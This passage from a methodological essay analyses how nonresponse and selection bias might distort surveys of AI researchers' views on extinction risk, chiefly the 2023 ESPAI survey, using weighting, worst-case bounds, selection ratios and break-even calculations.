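Weighting by region would probably make the field look more worried about extinction. Grace and colleagues grouped the HLMI forecasts of 1,609 respondents by the region where they studied as undergraduates, and 624 of those respondents (39%) had studied in Asia. AI Impacts assumes that the published relative response rate of 84% is for people who studied in Asia, not people who live there now. If so, people who studied there were about 46% of those invited, and their answers would get a weight of 1.19, compared with 0.88 for everyone else's.

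Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The shares by region are unpublished, but assumed shares of 55% for Asia and 42% for everyone else would fit the regional medians of 10% and 5%. With those shares, the weighted total would be 0.46 × 55 + 0.54 × 42, or 48%, one point higher than the published result. The overall median would still be 5%, because fewer than half would have given 10% or more.

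The same weights would make the HLMI forecast about ten months earlier, since respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. On the question about long-run outcomes, the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in every region, so it is unclear which way any correction would shift the answers.

### When weighting reduces bias

Weighting on a trait reduces bias only if the trait is related to both whether people respond and what they think, since otherwise it caused no bias.

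Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out how weighting affects both bias and variance, which is how much a result would differ by chance if the organisers repeated the survey. They also simulated surveys in which people fell into ten cells and the true average was 26.4. The table gives the typical errors (root mean squared errors) for samples of 2,000 people with a 52% response rate.

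| Trait's link to response | Trait's link to answers | Effect on bias | Effect on variance | Typical error, unweighted | Typical error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | None | Almost none | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Strong | None | None | Rises | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Weak | Strong | Little | Falls | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Strong | Strong | Falls | Falls | 7.02 | 0.42 |

The fall in variance is surprising because statisticians had often described weighting as reducing bias but increasing variance. Variance can fall because chance alone can leave a sample with too many people from one cell. If people in different cells hold different opinions, correcting that imbalance removes some of the random error.

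Little and Vartivarian conclude that organisers should look first for traits that predict the answers and only then for ones that predict response. By that standard, citations are a poor choice for ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes, because they predict response fairly well but hardly predict the answers. This puts them close to the second row. Region is a better choice for forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, because it clearly predicts those.

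Surveys usually apply one set of weights to every question. Little and Vartivarian suggest estimating the error for each question with and without weights, then weighting only where that reduces the estimated error. ESPAI's organisers could, for example, weight the timing forecasts by region and leave other questions unweighted. In the simulations, this approach performed best overall, although it often kept the weights when they increased the error.

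The simulations also show the best case for weighting, because respondents within each cell were a random sample of that cell. When they aren't, weighting can make the bias worse. Suppose that 40% of everyone invited would give extinction at least a 10% chance, and that ESPAI found 47% because worried people were more likely to respond. Weighting by region would raise the figure to 48%, further from the true 40%, because the shortage of respondents from Asia had partly offset the bias from worried people responding more.

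Reweighting on a rare trait changes the results little, even if the trait is closely related to opinion. Suppose people who signed one of the 2023 open letters about AI risk were 3% of respondents but 1.3% of those invited, and that 90% of the signatories gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Weighting the signatories down to 1.3% would lower the overall share giving that answer from 38% to about 37%.

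### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, because the result depends more heavily on some people's answers. *Weighting Adjustments*, an online guide, gives a rule from the statistician Leslie Kish for how much the variance increases. Dividing the number of answers by that increase gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + cv²)

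Here n is the number of answers and cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their average). This effective sample size accounts only for the loss of precision, while Meng's also accounts for bias.

In the citation example, 20.7% of respondents have a weight of 1.45 and the others 0.88, which makes cv² about 0.053. The 2,704 answers to the outcome question therefore have an effective sample size of 2,704 / 1.053, or about 2,570. The margin of error stays at 1.9 points after rounding. If citations, sector, gender and region were unrelated to one another, weighting on all four would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,320 and raise the margin of error to 2.0 points.

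Kish's rule assumes that the traits barely predict the answers. In Little and Vartivarian's simulation where the traits were strongly linked to both response and answers, the rule gave a typical error of 0.61 for the weighted average, but the actual error was 0.42.

For ESPAI, missing information about respondents would reduce precision more than the weights would. Grace and colleagues seem to have citation counts only for the 369 respondents they looked up. If they weighted only those people's answers, the margin of error would be about 5.2 points, which is too large to justify a correction of a tenth of a point. They would need to look up the other 2,400 or so respondents before weighting. The target shares would still be estimates, since they come partly from a sample of 589 nonrespondents.

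### Which surveys of AI researchers report weighted results

None of the three large surveys of AI researchers examined most closely here (ESPAI in 2023, Zhang and colleagues' in 2019 and UCL's in 2024) seems to have reported weighted results for researchers. Zhang and colleagues describe weights only for the 2,000 American adults whose opinions they compared with the researchers'. The survey firm YouGov supplied those weights to make the sample of adults representative of the country, so the comparison is between a weighted sample of the public and an apparently unweighted sample of researchers.

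Zhang and colleagues published the traits of respondents and nonrespondents, which makes a rough correction possible without assuming any population shares. People with academic jobs were 80% of respondents and 68% of nonrespondents. The response rate was 17%, so people with academic jobs were about 70% of everyone contacted, and the weights would be 0.88 for them and 1.5 for everyone else. But on a scale from 0 to 3, academics and industry researchers differed by only 0.02 in their average rating of the importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values. If people without academic jobs answered like industry researchers, weighting would change the overall average by about 0.002.

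In their 2026 paper on the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues mention no weighting, although they accept there was probably some self-selection. Country would be an obvious trait to weight by. Of the respondents who named where they worked, 25% said the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China, and the survey was available only in English. A British university's survey may well have attracted too many researchers based in the UK, but correcting for this requires knowing where all 99,516 people emailed were based. The team could estimate that from the affiliations on those people's papers.

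O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, the 2025 survey by Bao and colleagues, and a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They don't mention weighting for any of these, but a short summary could easily leave it out. Weighting would help little with the smallest expert surveys, such as the 2025 one by O'Brien and colleagues, whose 53 respondents are too few to divide into cells.

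A reader named Joshua called for weighting in a comment on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. He thought the published comparisons between groups implied that weighting would "only have small effects". The exception was that it would widen the distributions, because women were more uncertain and less likely to respond. The calculations above support his guess that the effects would be small. The widening is more doubtful. Grace and colleagues report that women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so giving them more weight could just as easily narrow the spread of answers.

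To replace the assumed opinion shares with real ones, a reader can start with region, because most respondents' region of undergraduate study seems to be known. The calculation would take only a few minutes if the public file of answers includes it.

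## Testing how much selection would overturn a result

If worried researchers are more likely to respond than unworried ones with the same job and seniority, weighting can't correct for it. But we can work out how strong that tendency would have to be to change a particular result. Some of ESPAI's results would change with very little selection, and others only with a lot.

### Bounds that assume nothing

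The most cautious method is to assume nothing about nonrespondents and work out the lowest and highest values a result could take. The economist Charles Manski is best known for developing these worst-case bounds. If r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who hold a view, then

lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The share of everyone invited who hold a view is lowest if no nonrespondent holds it and highest if they all do. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and the response rate was 15%. The share among everyone invited therefore lies between about 6% and 91%. These bounds are 85 points apart for any question, however respondents answered, because 85% of those invited did not respond.

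The median is even less certain. The 15,681 nonrespondents are more than half of everyone invited, so the overall median would be 0% if they would all have answered 0%, and 100% if they would all have answered 100%, whatever the respondents answered. A median has useful bounds only when more than half of the people invited respond. At a response rate of 60%, the true median would have to lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the recorded answers, and at 90% between the 44th and 56th. This is why a worst-case calculation worked for the few people who left the 2023 survey partway but can't work for the many who never started it.

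About 1,028 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if no nonrespondents shared this view, at least one in 18 of the people with working addresses held it. This worst-case bound is enough to refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried, but showing that concern is widespread requires some assumption about nonrespondents.

### The selection ratio

The assumption that none of the 15,681 nonrespondents would have given a 10% chance is hard to believe. A more realistic test uses the selection ratio, k, which is the response rate among people with a view divided by the response rate among people without it.

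Let t be the true share of invited people who hold the view, and p the response rate of those who don't. People who hold the view then respond at a rate of k × p. The share of respondents who hold it is

s = t × k × p / [t × k × p + (1 − t) × p]

The p cancels out, and solving for t gives

t = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, the number of people with a view divided by the number without it. Selection multiplies the odds by k, so dividing the respondents' odds by k gives the true odds. The table applies the formula to the 38%, with an overall response rate of 15%.

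| Selection ratio (k) | True share | Response rate of people with the view | Response rate of everyone else | Share among nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 48% | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 17% | 34% | 11% | 13% |

In the first row, worried people were less likely to respond than the others, so the survey understated concern.

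The overall response rate does not appear in the formula, but a high one limits the ratio between the two groups' response rates, because neither group can respond at a rate above 100%. If 80% of the people invited had responded and 38% of them held the view, the ratio could not have been more than 1.4. With a 15% response rate, it could have been as high as 10. In that extreme case, only about 6% of the people invited would hold the view, which is the lower worst-case bound.

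### Christiano's estimate

The critic who objected to ESPAI's 15% response rate never estimated the size of the bias, but Paul Christiano did in a comment under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. He started from a rounded figure of 40% for the share giving at least a 10% chance. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, he put the true share at 20% (the formula gives 18%). But he thought a ratio of three was "implausibly large", and said even two would surprise him. He guessed a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction, so that the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%" (the formula gives 31% and 50%).

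One of his reasons was that people seemed to know only that the survey was about AI progress when they decided whether to take it, so there was no obvious mechanism for a large effect. Another was that the largest gaps between demographic groups were also about 1.5. But the industry gap is a little larger, with people outside industry probably 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to respond as people in it, depending on how many of those invited worked in industry.

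He also argued that a ratio of two would imply a serious "piranha problem", a statistician's name for the fact that one outcome can't have many large, independent causes, just as a small pond can't hold many piranhas. Suppose that several unrelated traits, each found in half of all researchers, doubled the response rate, and that their effects multiplied. With an overall response rate of 15%, there could be at most six such traits. With seven, the people who had all of them would need a response rate of 112%. An opinion picked at random is therefore unlikely to double the response rate. This argument is weaker for opinions about AI risk, because they concern the subject of the survey and so are more likely than most to have such a large effect.

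Christiano added that a fall from 40% to 20% would be a significant revision but probably no larger than other sources of error in the survey. The effect of question wording partly supports him. On the question about long-run outcomes, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% on the question about losing control of AI. Changing the question raised the odds by a factor of 1.7, about as much as a selection ratio of 1.7 would.

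### Break-even values

Instead of choosing a ratio and correcting the result, we can ask what ratio would overturn a claim. If a claim requires the true share to be at least c, the break-even ratio is

k = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − c) / c]

For a claim about a majority, c is 50% and the second part equals 1. The best-known finding of the 2023 survey is that the median researcher gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. That finding requires at least half of researchers to give 5% or more, and 57.8% of respondents did. The break-even ratio is therefore 57.8 / 42.2, or about 1.37.

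A small difference in response rates would be enough to overturn the result. If half of researchers would give at least 5% and half would give less, response rates of about 17% in the first group and 13% in the second would produce the published 57.8%. Allowing for sampling error, the break-even ratio between the two rates ranges from about 1.27 to 1.48.

The table gives break-even ratios for this and other claims from the 2023 survey. The shares come from Grace and colleagues, except the 10% in the fifth row, which comes from their preprint.

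| Claim about AI researchers | Share of respondents | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At least half give loss of control leading to extinction or similar a 10% chance or more | 51% | 1.04 |
| At least half give extremely bad outcomes 5% or more | 57.8% | 1.37 |
| At least a quarter give extremely bad outcomes 10% or more | 38% | 1.8 |
| At least a tenth give extremely bad outcomes 10% or more | 38% | 5.5 |
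| At least one in 20 give extremely bad outcomes 25% or more | 10% | 2.1 |
| Most want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 2.3 |
| Most think false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 6.1 |
| Most think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones | 68% | 2.1 |
| Most think concerns about AI risk are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research | 55% | 1.2 |

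The exact median is therefore sensitive to who responds, but the finding that a sizeable minority of researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance is robust. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, that minority would still be 17% of everyone invited.

The claims in the last two rows would fail only if optimists or sceptics were more likely than others to respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond instead, as the survey's critics suspect, the true shares would probably be higher than 68% and 55%.

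Grace and colleagues are more confident about the majority, writing that the similar answers across several questions, surveys and groups of respondents appear to be "robust evidence" that most AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe. But the questions went to the same set of respondents, so if worried people were overrepresented, the answers to all of them would have been higher. Agreement between questions is therefore very little evidence against selection, though it is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one wording. The claim could withstand more selection if "nontrivial" can mean less than 5%, because at least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes some probability above zero, which raises the break-even ratio to about 1.8.

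Other surveys that report narrow majorities have the same problem. Sandle reports that more than half of the researchers in a 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this result is hard to assess without the exact share. The break-even ratio would be 1.2 if the share were 55% and 3 if it were 75%.

Claims about which of two opinions is more popular can be even weaker. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to AI Impacts, 38% chose a faster rate than the current one and 35% a slower one. If people who wanted faster progress were just 1.11 times as likely to respond as people who wanted slower progress, the two groups would actually be equal in size. With 675 answers, the gap could also easily be due to chance.

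### How much selection would have to change to create a trend

A similar calculation works for trends. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If opinion had not changed, the selection ratio must have fallen by a factor of 1.5, for example from 1.5 to 1.

Payment is a poor explanation for such a change. AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that it had usually offered money in the 2022 survey too, including $50 in the final round, although the 2022 methods page doesn't mention payment.

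AI Impacts reports that the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in the 2016 survey to 9% in the 2022 survey. For selection alone to explain the rise, this group's response rate relative to everyone else's would have had to become about 3.2 times as large. That would be a large change, but the 9% was only about 50 people, so chance could also have contributed.

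### Where the median would fall

A ratio above 1.37 would push the median below 5%, but how far below depends on how people round their answers. In 2023, about 20% of respondents gave an answer from 5% to just under 10% (57.8% minus 38%), and presumably nearly all of them wrote exactly 5%. These answers run from the 42nd to the 62nd percentile, so the median stays at 5% under a range of assumptions.

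Correcting for selection in the other direction could raise the median to 10%, but only if people who gave less than 10% were at least 1.6 times as likely to respond as people who gave more. If selection fell between the two thresholds, the published median would be right even if many other published figures were wrong.

The published figures also limit how far the median could fall. At least 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero, so at most 36% answered 0%. If everyone who gave at least 5% was k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the median would stay above zero until k reached about 1.9. For k between 1.37 and 1.9, the median would probably be 1% or 2%, because people seldom answer 3% or 4%. One could calculate the exact median from the public file of anonymised answers.

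A single ratio treats someone who answers 10% like someone who answers 90%. It may be more realistic to assume that response rises gradually with worry:

| Answer for extremely bad outcomes | Share of respondents | Assumed relative response rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% | 1 | 52% |
| 5% to under 10% | 20% | 1.25 | 19% |
| 10% to under 25% | 28% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 25% or more | 10% | 2 | 6% |

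The last column is each group's share of respondents divided by its relative response rate, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The share giving at least 5% falls to 48%, so the median drops just below 5%. The share giving at least 10% is 29%, the same as with a single ratio of 1.5.

Joshua, the commenter who had asked for weighted results, suspected that many people wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". In response to a similar worry, AI Impacts says that someone whose real guess was tiny would more naturally write 0% or 1%. If Joshua is right, no assumption about nonrespondents could correct the median of 5%, because the recorded answers themselves would be too high.

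### The direct extinction questions

Grace and colleagues report that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the direct extinction questions, depending on which of the three versions they received. In one passage they write "greater than 10%", which can't be right. The median answer to the version about losing control was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had given more than 10%.

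| Question | Share of respondents giving at least 10% | True share if k = 1.5 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar within 100 years | 41% | 32% | 26% | 19% |
| Extinction or similar, no time limit | 47% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
| Extinction or similar through loss of control | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

The median of 10% for losing control is not robust. The true median would be below 10% if researchers who would answer 10% or more had responded at a rate of 15.3% and the others at 14.7%, a ratio of 1.04. Chance could also explain the result, since the margin of error on the share answering 10% or more is nearly four points with 661 answers.

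The medians of 5% for the other two versions are a little more secure. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the answers to all three versions combined was also 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. The break-even ratio for the combined answers is therefore at least 1.22. The ratios for these two versions could be slightly lower, because the version about loss of control drew higher answers.

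The version with no time limit is also sensitive in the other direction. If people who gave less than 10% were just 1.13 times as likely to respond as people who gave 10% or more, the true median would be 10% instead of 5%. The share who gave at least 10% is a better single figure for this question. It was 47% among respondents, but the true share could be as low as 30% if that group was twice as likely to respond as the others, or as high as 57% if the others were 1.5 times as likely to respond.

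### What ratio is plausible

Demographic gaps in response are a natural starting point for judging how much opinions might affect it. In ESPAI, these gaps mostly imply response-rate ratios between about 1.3 and 1.9, and they reflect ordinary reasons for responding or not, such as workload and the appeal of $50. Opinions could affect response less than jobs do, since the invitation didn't mention risk, or more, since they directly influence whether a survey about the future of AI seems worthwhile.

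Surveys with an outside record to compare against allow a more direct estimate. Dividing the odds among respondents by the odds in the benchmark gives the selection ratio. Pew's telephone polls imply these ratios:

| Trait of American adults | Implied selection ratio |
|---|---|
| Worked with neighbours on a local problem | 9.8 |
| Volunteered through an organisation | 3.3 |
| Contacted a public official | 3.0 |
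| Are registered to vote | 1.4 |
| Call themselves conservative | 1.1 |
| Have no religion | 1.1 |
| Rate their health excellent or very good | 0.7 |

Some of these gaps may come from differences in question wording, or from people exaggerating their good deeds on the phone. The ratios also measure only the differences that remained after Pew weighted its results. Matching the phone numbers Pew called to voter records gives a cleaner figure, because it doesn't rely on self-reports. People who had voted in 2014 were about 1.8 times as likely to respond as people who hadn't.

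Christiano's suspicion of ratios above two is therefore reasonable for political and religious identity, but not for civic behaviour, where a ratio of three is quite possible. Worry about AI is an opinion, which suggests a lower ratio, but the ratio could be higher if people who want to influence the public debate see answering a survey as a small civic act. The ratio for voter registration is 1.37, the same as the ratio at which ESPAI's majority would disappear. An ordinary amount of selection could therefore overturn the claim that most researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

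Experiments on topic interest, such as the one by Groves, Presser and Dipko, can also help, but their results need converting because they compare people who are interested in a topic with people who aren't, while k compares people with different opinions. The two comparisons are the same only if everyone who is interested is worried and nobody else is.

Suppose that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were twice as likely to respond as the rest. If Grace and colleagues did swap two figures in their table on engagement, the selection ratio between people who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% and everyone else would be only 1.03. Even strong selection by interest would then have overrepresented worried researchers only slightly. With the figures as published, the ratio would be 1.5.

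Such experiments would probably overstate how much interest in the topic affects ESPAI, because their participants know the topic when they decide whether to take part.

It is reasonable to check every result against ratios of 0.67 and 1.5, and important results against 2 as well. A ratio of 3 is a severe test, since it would mean that a third of the worried researchers took part, compared with a ninth of the others. That shouldn't be ruled out entirely, because some recipients already knew the survey, but it would take much stronger recognition or feelings than anyone has found so far.

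### Modelling the nonrespondents directly

The selection ratio starts with an assumption about how opinions affect response. A pattern-mixture model instead divides people by whether they responded, and starts with an assumption about how the two groups' answers differ. Let R be the result among respondents, m the nonrespondent share, and δ the assumed amount by which nonrespondents fall below respondents. Then

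true result = R − m × δ

This uses the first bias formula with an assumed difference in place of the unknown one. To bring the 57.8% down to 50%, δ would have to be 9.2 points, which means that 48.6% of nonrespondents would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This is the same scenario as a selection ratio of 1.37, but some people may find it easier to judge whether a nine-point gap is likely.

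Pattern-mixture models also work for averages, which the selection-ratio formula doesn't cover. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 16.2%. If nonrespondents would have averaged half that, the mean for everyone invited would be 9.3%.

The model can also divide nonrespondents into several groups, such as people who object to questions about extinction and people who resemble the respondents. If the objectors would all have answered below 5%, they would have to make up 16% of nonrespondents, or about 2,500 people, to undo the majority who answered at least 5%. If they would all have answered below 10%, they would have to make up 40% of nonrespondents to lower the share answering at least 10% from 38% to 25%.

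An analyst can also replace the single value of δ with a range of values, some more likely than others. Suppose an analyst thinks nonrespondents are as likely to be more worried than respondents as less worried, and that the two groups' shares giving at least 10% probably differ by no more than five points and almost certainly by no more than ten. A bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points represents these beliefs. The estimate stays at 38%, but its margin of error grows from 1.8 points to about 8.5. Another analyst, who expects nonrespondents to be about five points less worried, with the same standard deviation, would get an estimate of 34% and the same margin of error.

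A follow-up survey of nonrespondents could show which analyst is right, which the existing responses can't. 400 answers would be enough to detect a gap well below the 9.2 points needed to overturn the majority.

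## Whether the surveys overstate or understate concern

Critics of ESPAI usually assume that nonrespondents are less worried about AI than respondents. AI Impacts accepts that some worried people are more eager to take part, but thinks the effect is small and that other gaps in the sample bias the results in the opposite direction. Nobody has the nonrespondents' answers, so both sides have to argue from which kinds of people are missing and what researchers have said in other surveys.

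### Researchers with ties to AI safety

People who work on AI safety are probably more likely than others to answer a survey about the future of AI, and a panel that began in 2025 gives a rough idea of how much more likely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel (LEAP), whose members forecast AI's progress and effects every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, invited top-cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. It usually invited everyone who met its criteria, drawing random samples only from some of the longest lists. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. In the first three surveys, 339 experts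 took part.

Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of these respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. The percentages imply a selection ratio of about 2.4, but this is rough because some respondents came from later lists and recommendations rather than the original invitations. The definition of a tie is also broad, and includes anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has had funding from the movement. LEAP also requires much more commitment than ESPAI, with a survey of about 40 minutes every month for $2,000 a year, so it may attract enthusiasts more strongly.

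Even if people who work on AI safety were 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, ESPAI's results would not change much, provided they were a small share of the people invited. Suppose that they were 4% of the people invited in 2023, and that 90% of them would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. They would then have made up 9% of respondents, close to the upper limit of 10.3% that AI Impacts infers from its question about prior thought. The true share giving at least a 10% chance would be 35%, compared with the published 38%.

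Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers by raking, matching respondents to invitees on ties to effective altruism, employment at a top AI lab, age, experience, gender, continent and education. Weighting cut the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and barely changed the main forecasts. That is encouraging, but those forecasts covered topics such as electricity use and scores on mathematics tests. People with ties to effective altruism may differ from their colleagues much more about extinction than on those topics.

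Selection effects could also extend beyond the safety community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people working in AI and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. If people who have never come across those ideas tend to ignore surveys about AI's future, the sample will overrepresent worried people even if every safety researcher is excluded. AI Impacts' comparison by prior thought can't rule this out, because it covers only respondents.

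### Sceptics who reject the premise

Thomas Dietterich, who declined the 2023 survey after reading it, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. According to Scientific American, he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question on long-run outcomes. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending extremely badly if it does, puts the overall risk at 5%, but ESPAI records the 10%. Doubts about whether such systems will be built are fairly common. In UCL's survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 24% of researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 51% agreed.

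The direct extinction questions avoid the problem, because they ask about "future AI advances" and don't require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Their medians were still 5% or 10%. So that assumption doesn't explain the answers ESPAI received, although it could have discouraged people like Dietterich from responding, and their answers would presumably have been lower.

Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He called such vague notions "a smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. ESPAI's results suggest that the vagueness did not inflate estimates of the risk, since the version of the question that named a mechanism, human inability to control advanced AI, had the higher median.

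The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum relied instead on the impressions of two computer science professors. One of them, who had run surveys and was sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, found the results out of line with what friends and colleagues said. This is better than the average anecdote because the professor had no obvious wish to play the risk down. Paul Christiano replied in the comments under AI Impacts' announcement that his own impressions of academic opinion broadly matched the survey, though he agreed that many researchers are extremely sceptical. Christiano works on AI safety, so the academics he talks to may be as unrepresentative as the professor's friends and colleagues.

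Both impressions could be accurate. Christiano thought the typical machine-learning researcher hadn't considered AI's effects very seriously but would find a range of bad outcomes plausible when asked. Such a researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% in a survey but never mention it to a colleague. The professor would then hear little concern even if ESPAI's sample were representative.

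### Funders, organisers and the choice of questions

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and from Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American reports that these links have made some researchers suspicious of the survey's framing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist who has studied effective altruism's campaigns on AI safety, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they think it comes at the expense of other issues. She said a growing number of people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

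Katja Grace replied that such criticism is hard to prevent, and that she could "probably denounce EA or something". She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the FAQ on AI Impacts' methods, she argues that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 of a funder's money on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to create some.

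Her argument about the payments is stronger than the one about easy money. Paying respondents tends to bring in people who don't much care about the topic, and an organiser who wanted to find alarm would not want them in the sample. But money may be easy to find precisely when organisers and funders already share an interest, and that shared interest can affect which questions a survey includes even if no one is dishonest.

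The 2023 invitation named the organisers' affiliations but not their funders, so funding could affect who responded only among people who already knew about it. Criticism of the funding is therefore mainly about framing, which correcting for nonresponse would not address.

Other surveys have sponsors and organisers with interests too. Open Philanthropy granted $1,071,000 over two years for LEAP as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, according to its grant page, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Yet LEAP's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, supported UCL's survey, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. The survey's organisers study the social effects of technology, and O’Donovan and colleagues present their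 finding on existential risk as "a corrective" to the focus of AI safety research.

Both teams also published results that didn't suit them. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, but found that the two groups largely agreed about AI's harms. ESPAI's organisers reported that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. An organiser's sympathies are a good reason to read the questions closely, but they don't show in which direction the sample is biased.

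Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face made the more specific complaint to Scientific American that ESPAI's six venues leave out two leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers there may well worry less about extinction and more about discrimination or surveillance than those in ESPAI's sampling frame. Adding them would probably have little effect on the totals unless they were numerous, but without them ESPAI's results don't represent everyone who studies AI.

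The largest known framing effect comes from another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in Bouchard (2025), *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. Respondents gave a median of 5% when asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. When the form asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

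Grace replies for AI Impacts that, as far as she knows, this effect has been observed only once. She finds it hard to believe that people who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of 1%, since many others wrote 10% or 50% and presumably didn't mean tiny fractions too. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had time to correct a careless guess, gave similar or slightly higher answers. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't replace a test. The ESPAI organisers could find out whether AI researchers react the same way by giving the odds format to a random tenth of respondents. Even an effect a thousandth as large would matter far more than any plausible amount of nonresponse bias.

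### Missing researchers who might be more worried

The main argument that ESPAI understates concern is that it appears to include too few researchers from Asia, who gave higher probabilities of extinction. AI Impacts is right that this bias is in the opposite direction from the one its critics suspect, but it is small, about one percentage point in the earlier weighting example.

Staff at top AI labs are a larger underrepresented group. They made up 18% of LEAP's invitees but only 8% of its respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. By Murphy and colleagues' counts, 3.5% of people on the industry lists took part (57 of 1,640), compared with 11% on the policy lists (96 of 881), assuming everyone listed was invited.

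Lab staff might be more worried than other researchers, because they see the most capable systems first and the leaders of their labs expect human-level AI within a few years. Or they might be less worried, because people who expected the work to end in catastrophe would be less likely to take the job.

The evidence leans slightly towards people in industry as a whole being less worried. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, though only about 18 respondents worked in industry. In ESPAI the two sectors had the same medians. None of these comparisons separates the few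 leading labs from the rest of the industry, where most people do quite different work.

On this evidence, the surveys are more likely to overstate concern modestly than to understate it. People with ties to AI safety are more eager to respond, which raises measured concern, as do refusals like Dietterich's. The shortage of researchers from Asia lowers it slightly, and the missing lab staff could shift it in either direction.

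### What researchers said in other surveys

If ESPAI's respondents were unusually worried, we might expect other surveys of the profession to find less concern. Several reported lower figures, but they asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest result, from LEAP's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

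The table lists that figure alongside ESPAI's and those from five other groups. These groups include the language-processing researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held the same year.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
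| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Chance that the long-run impact of human-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Whether an AI catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| UCL, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
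| Field, published 2025 | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
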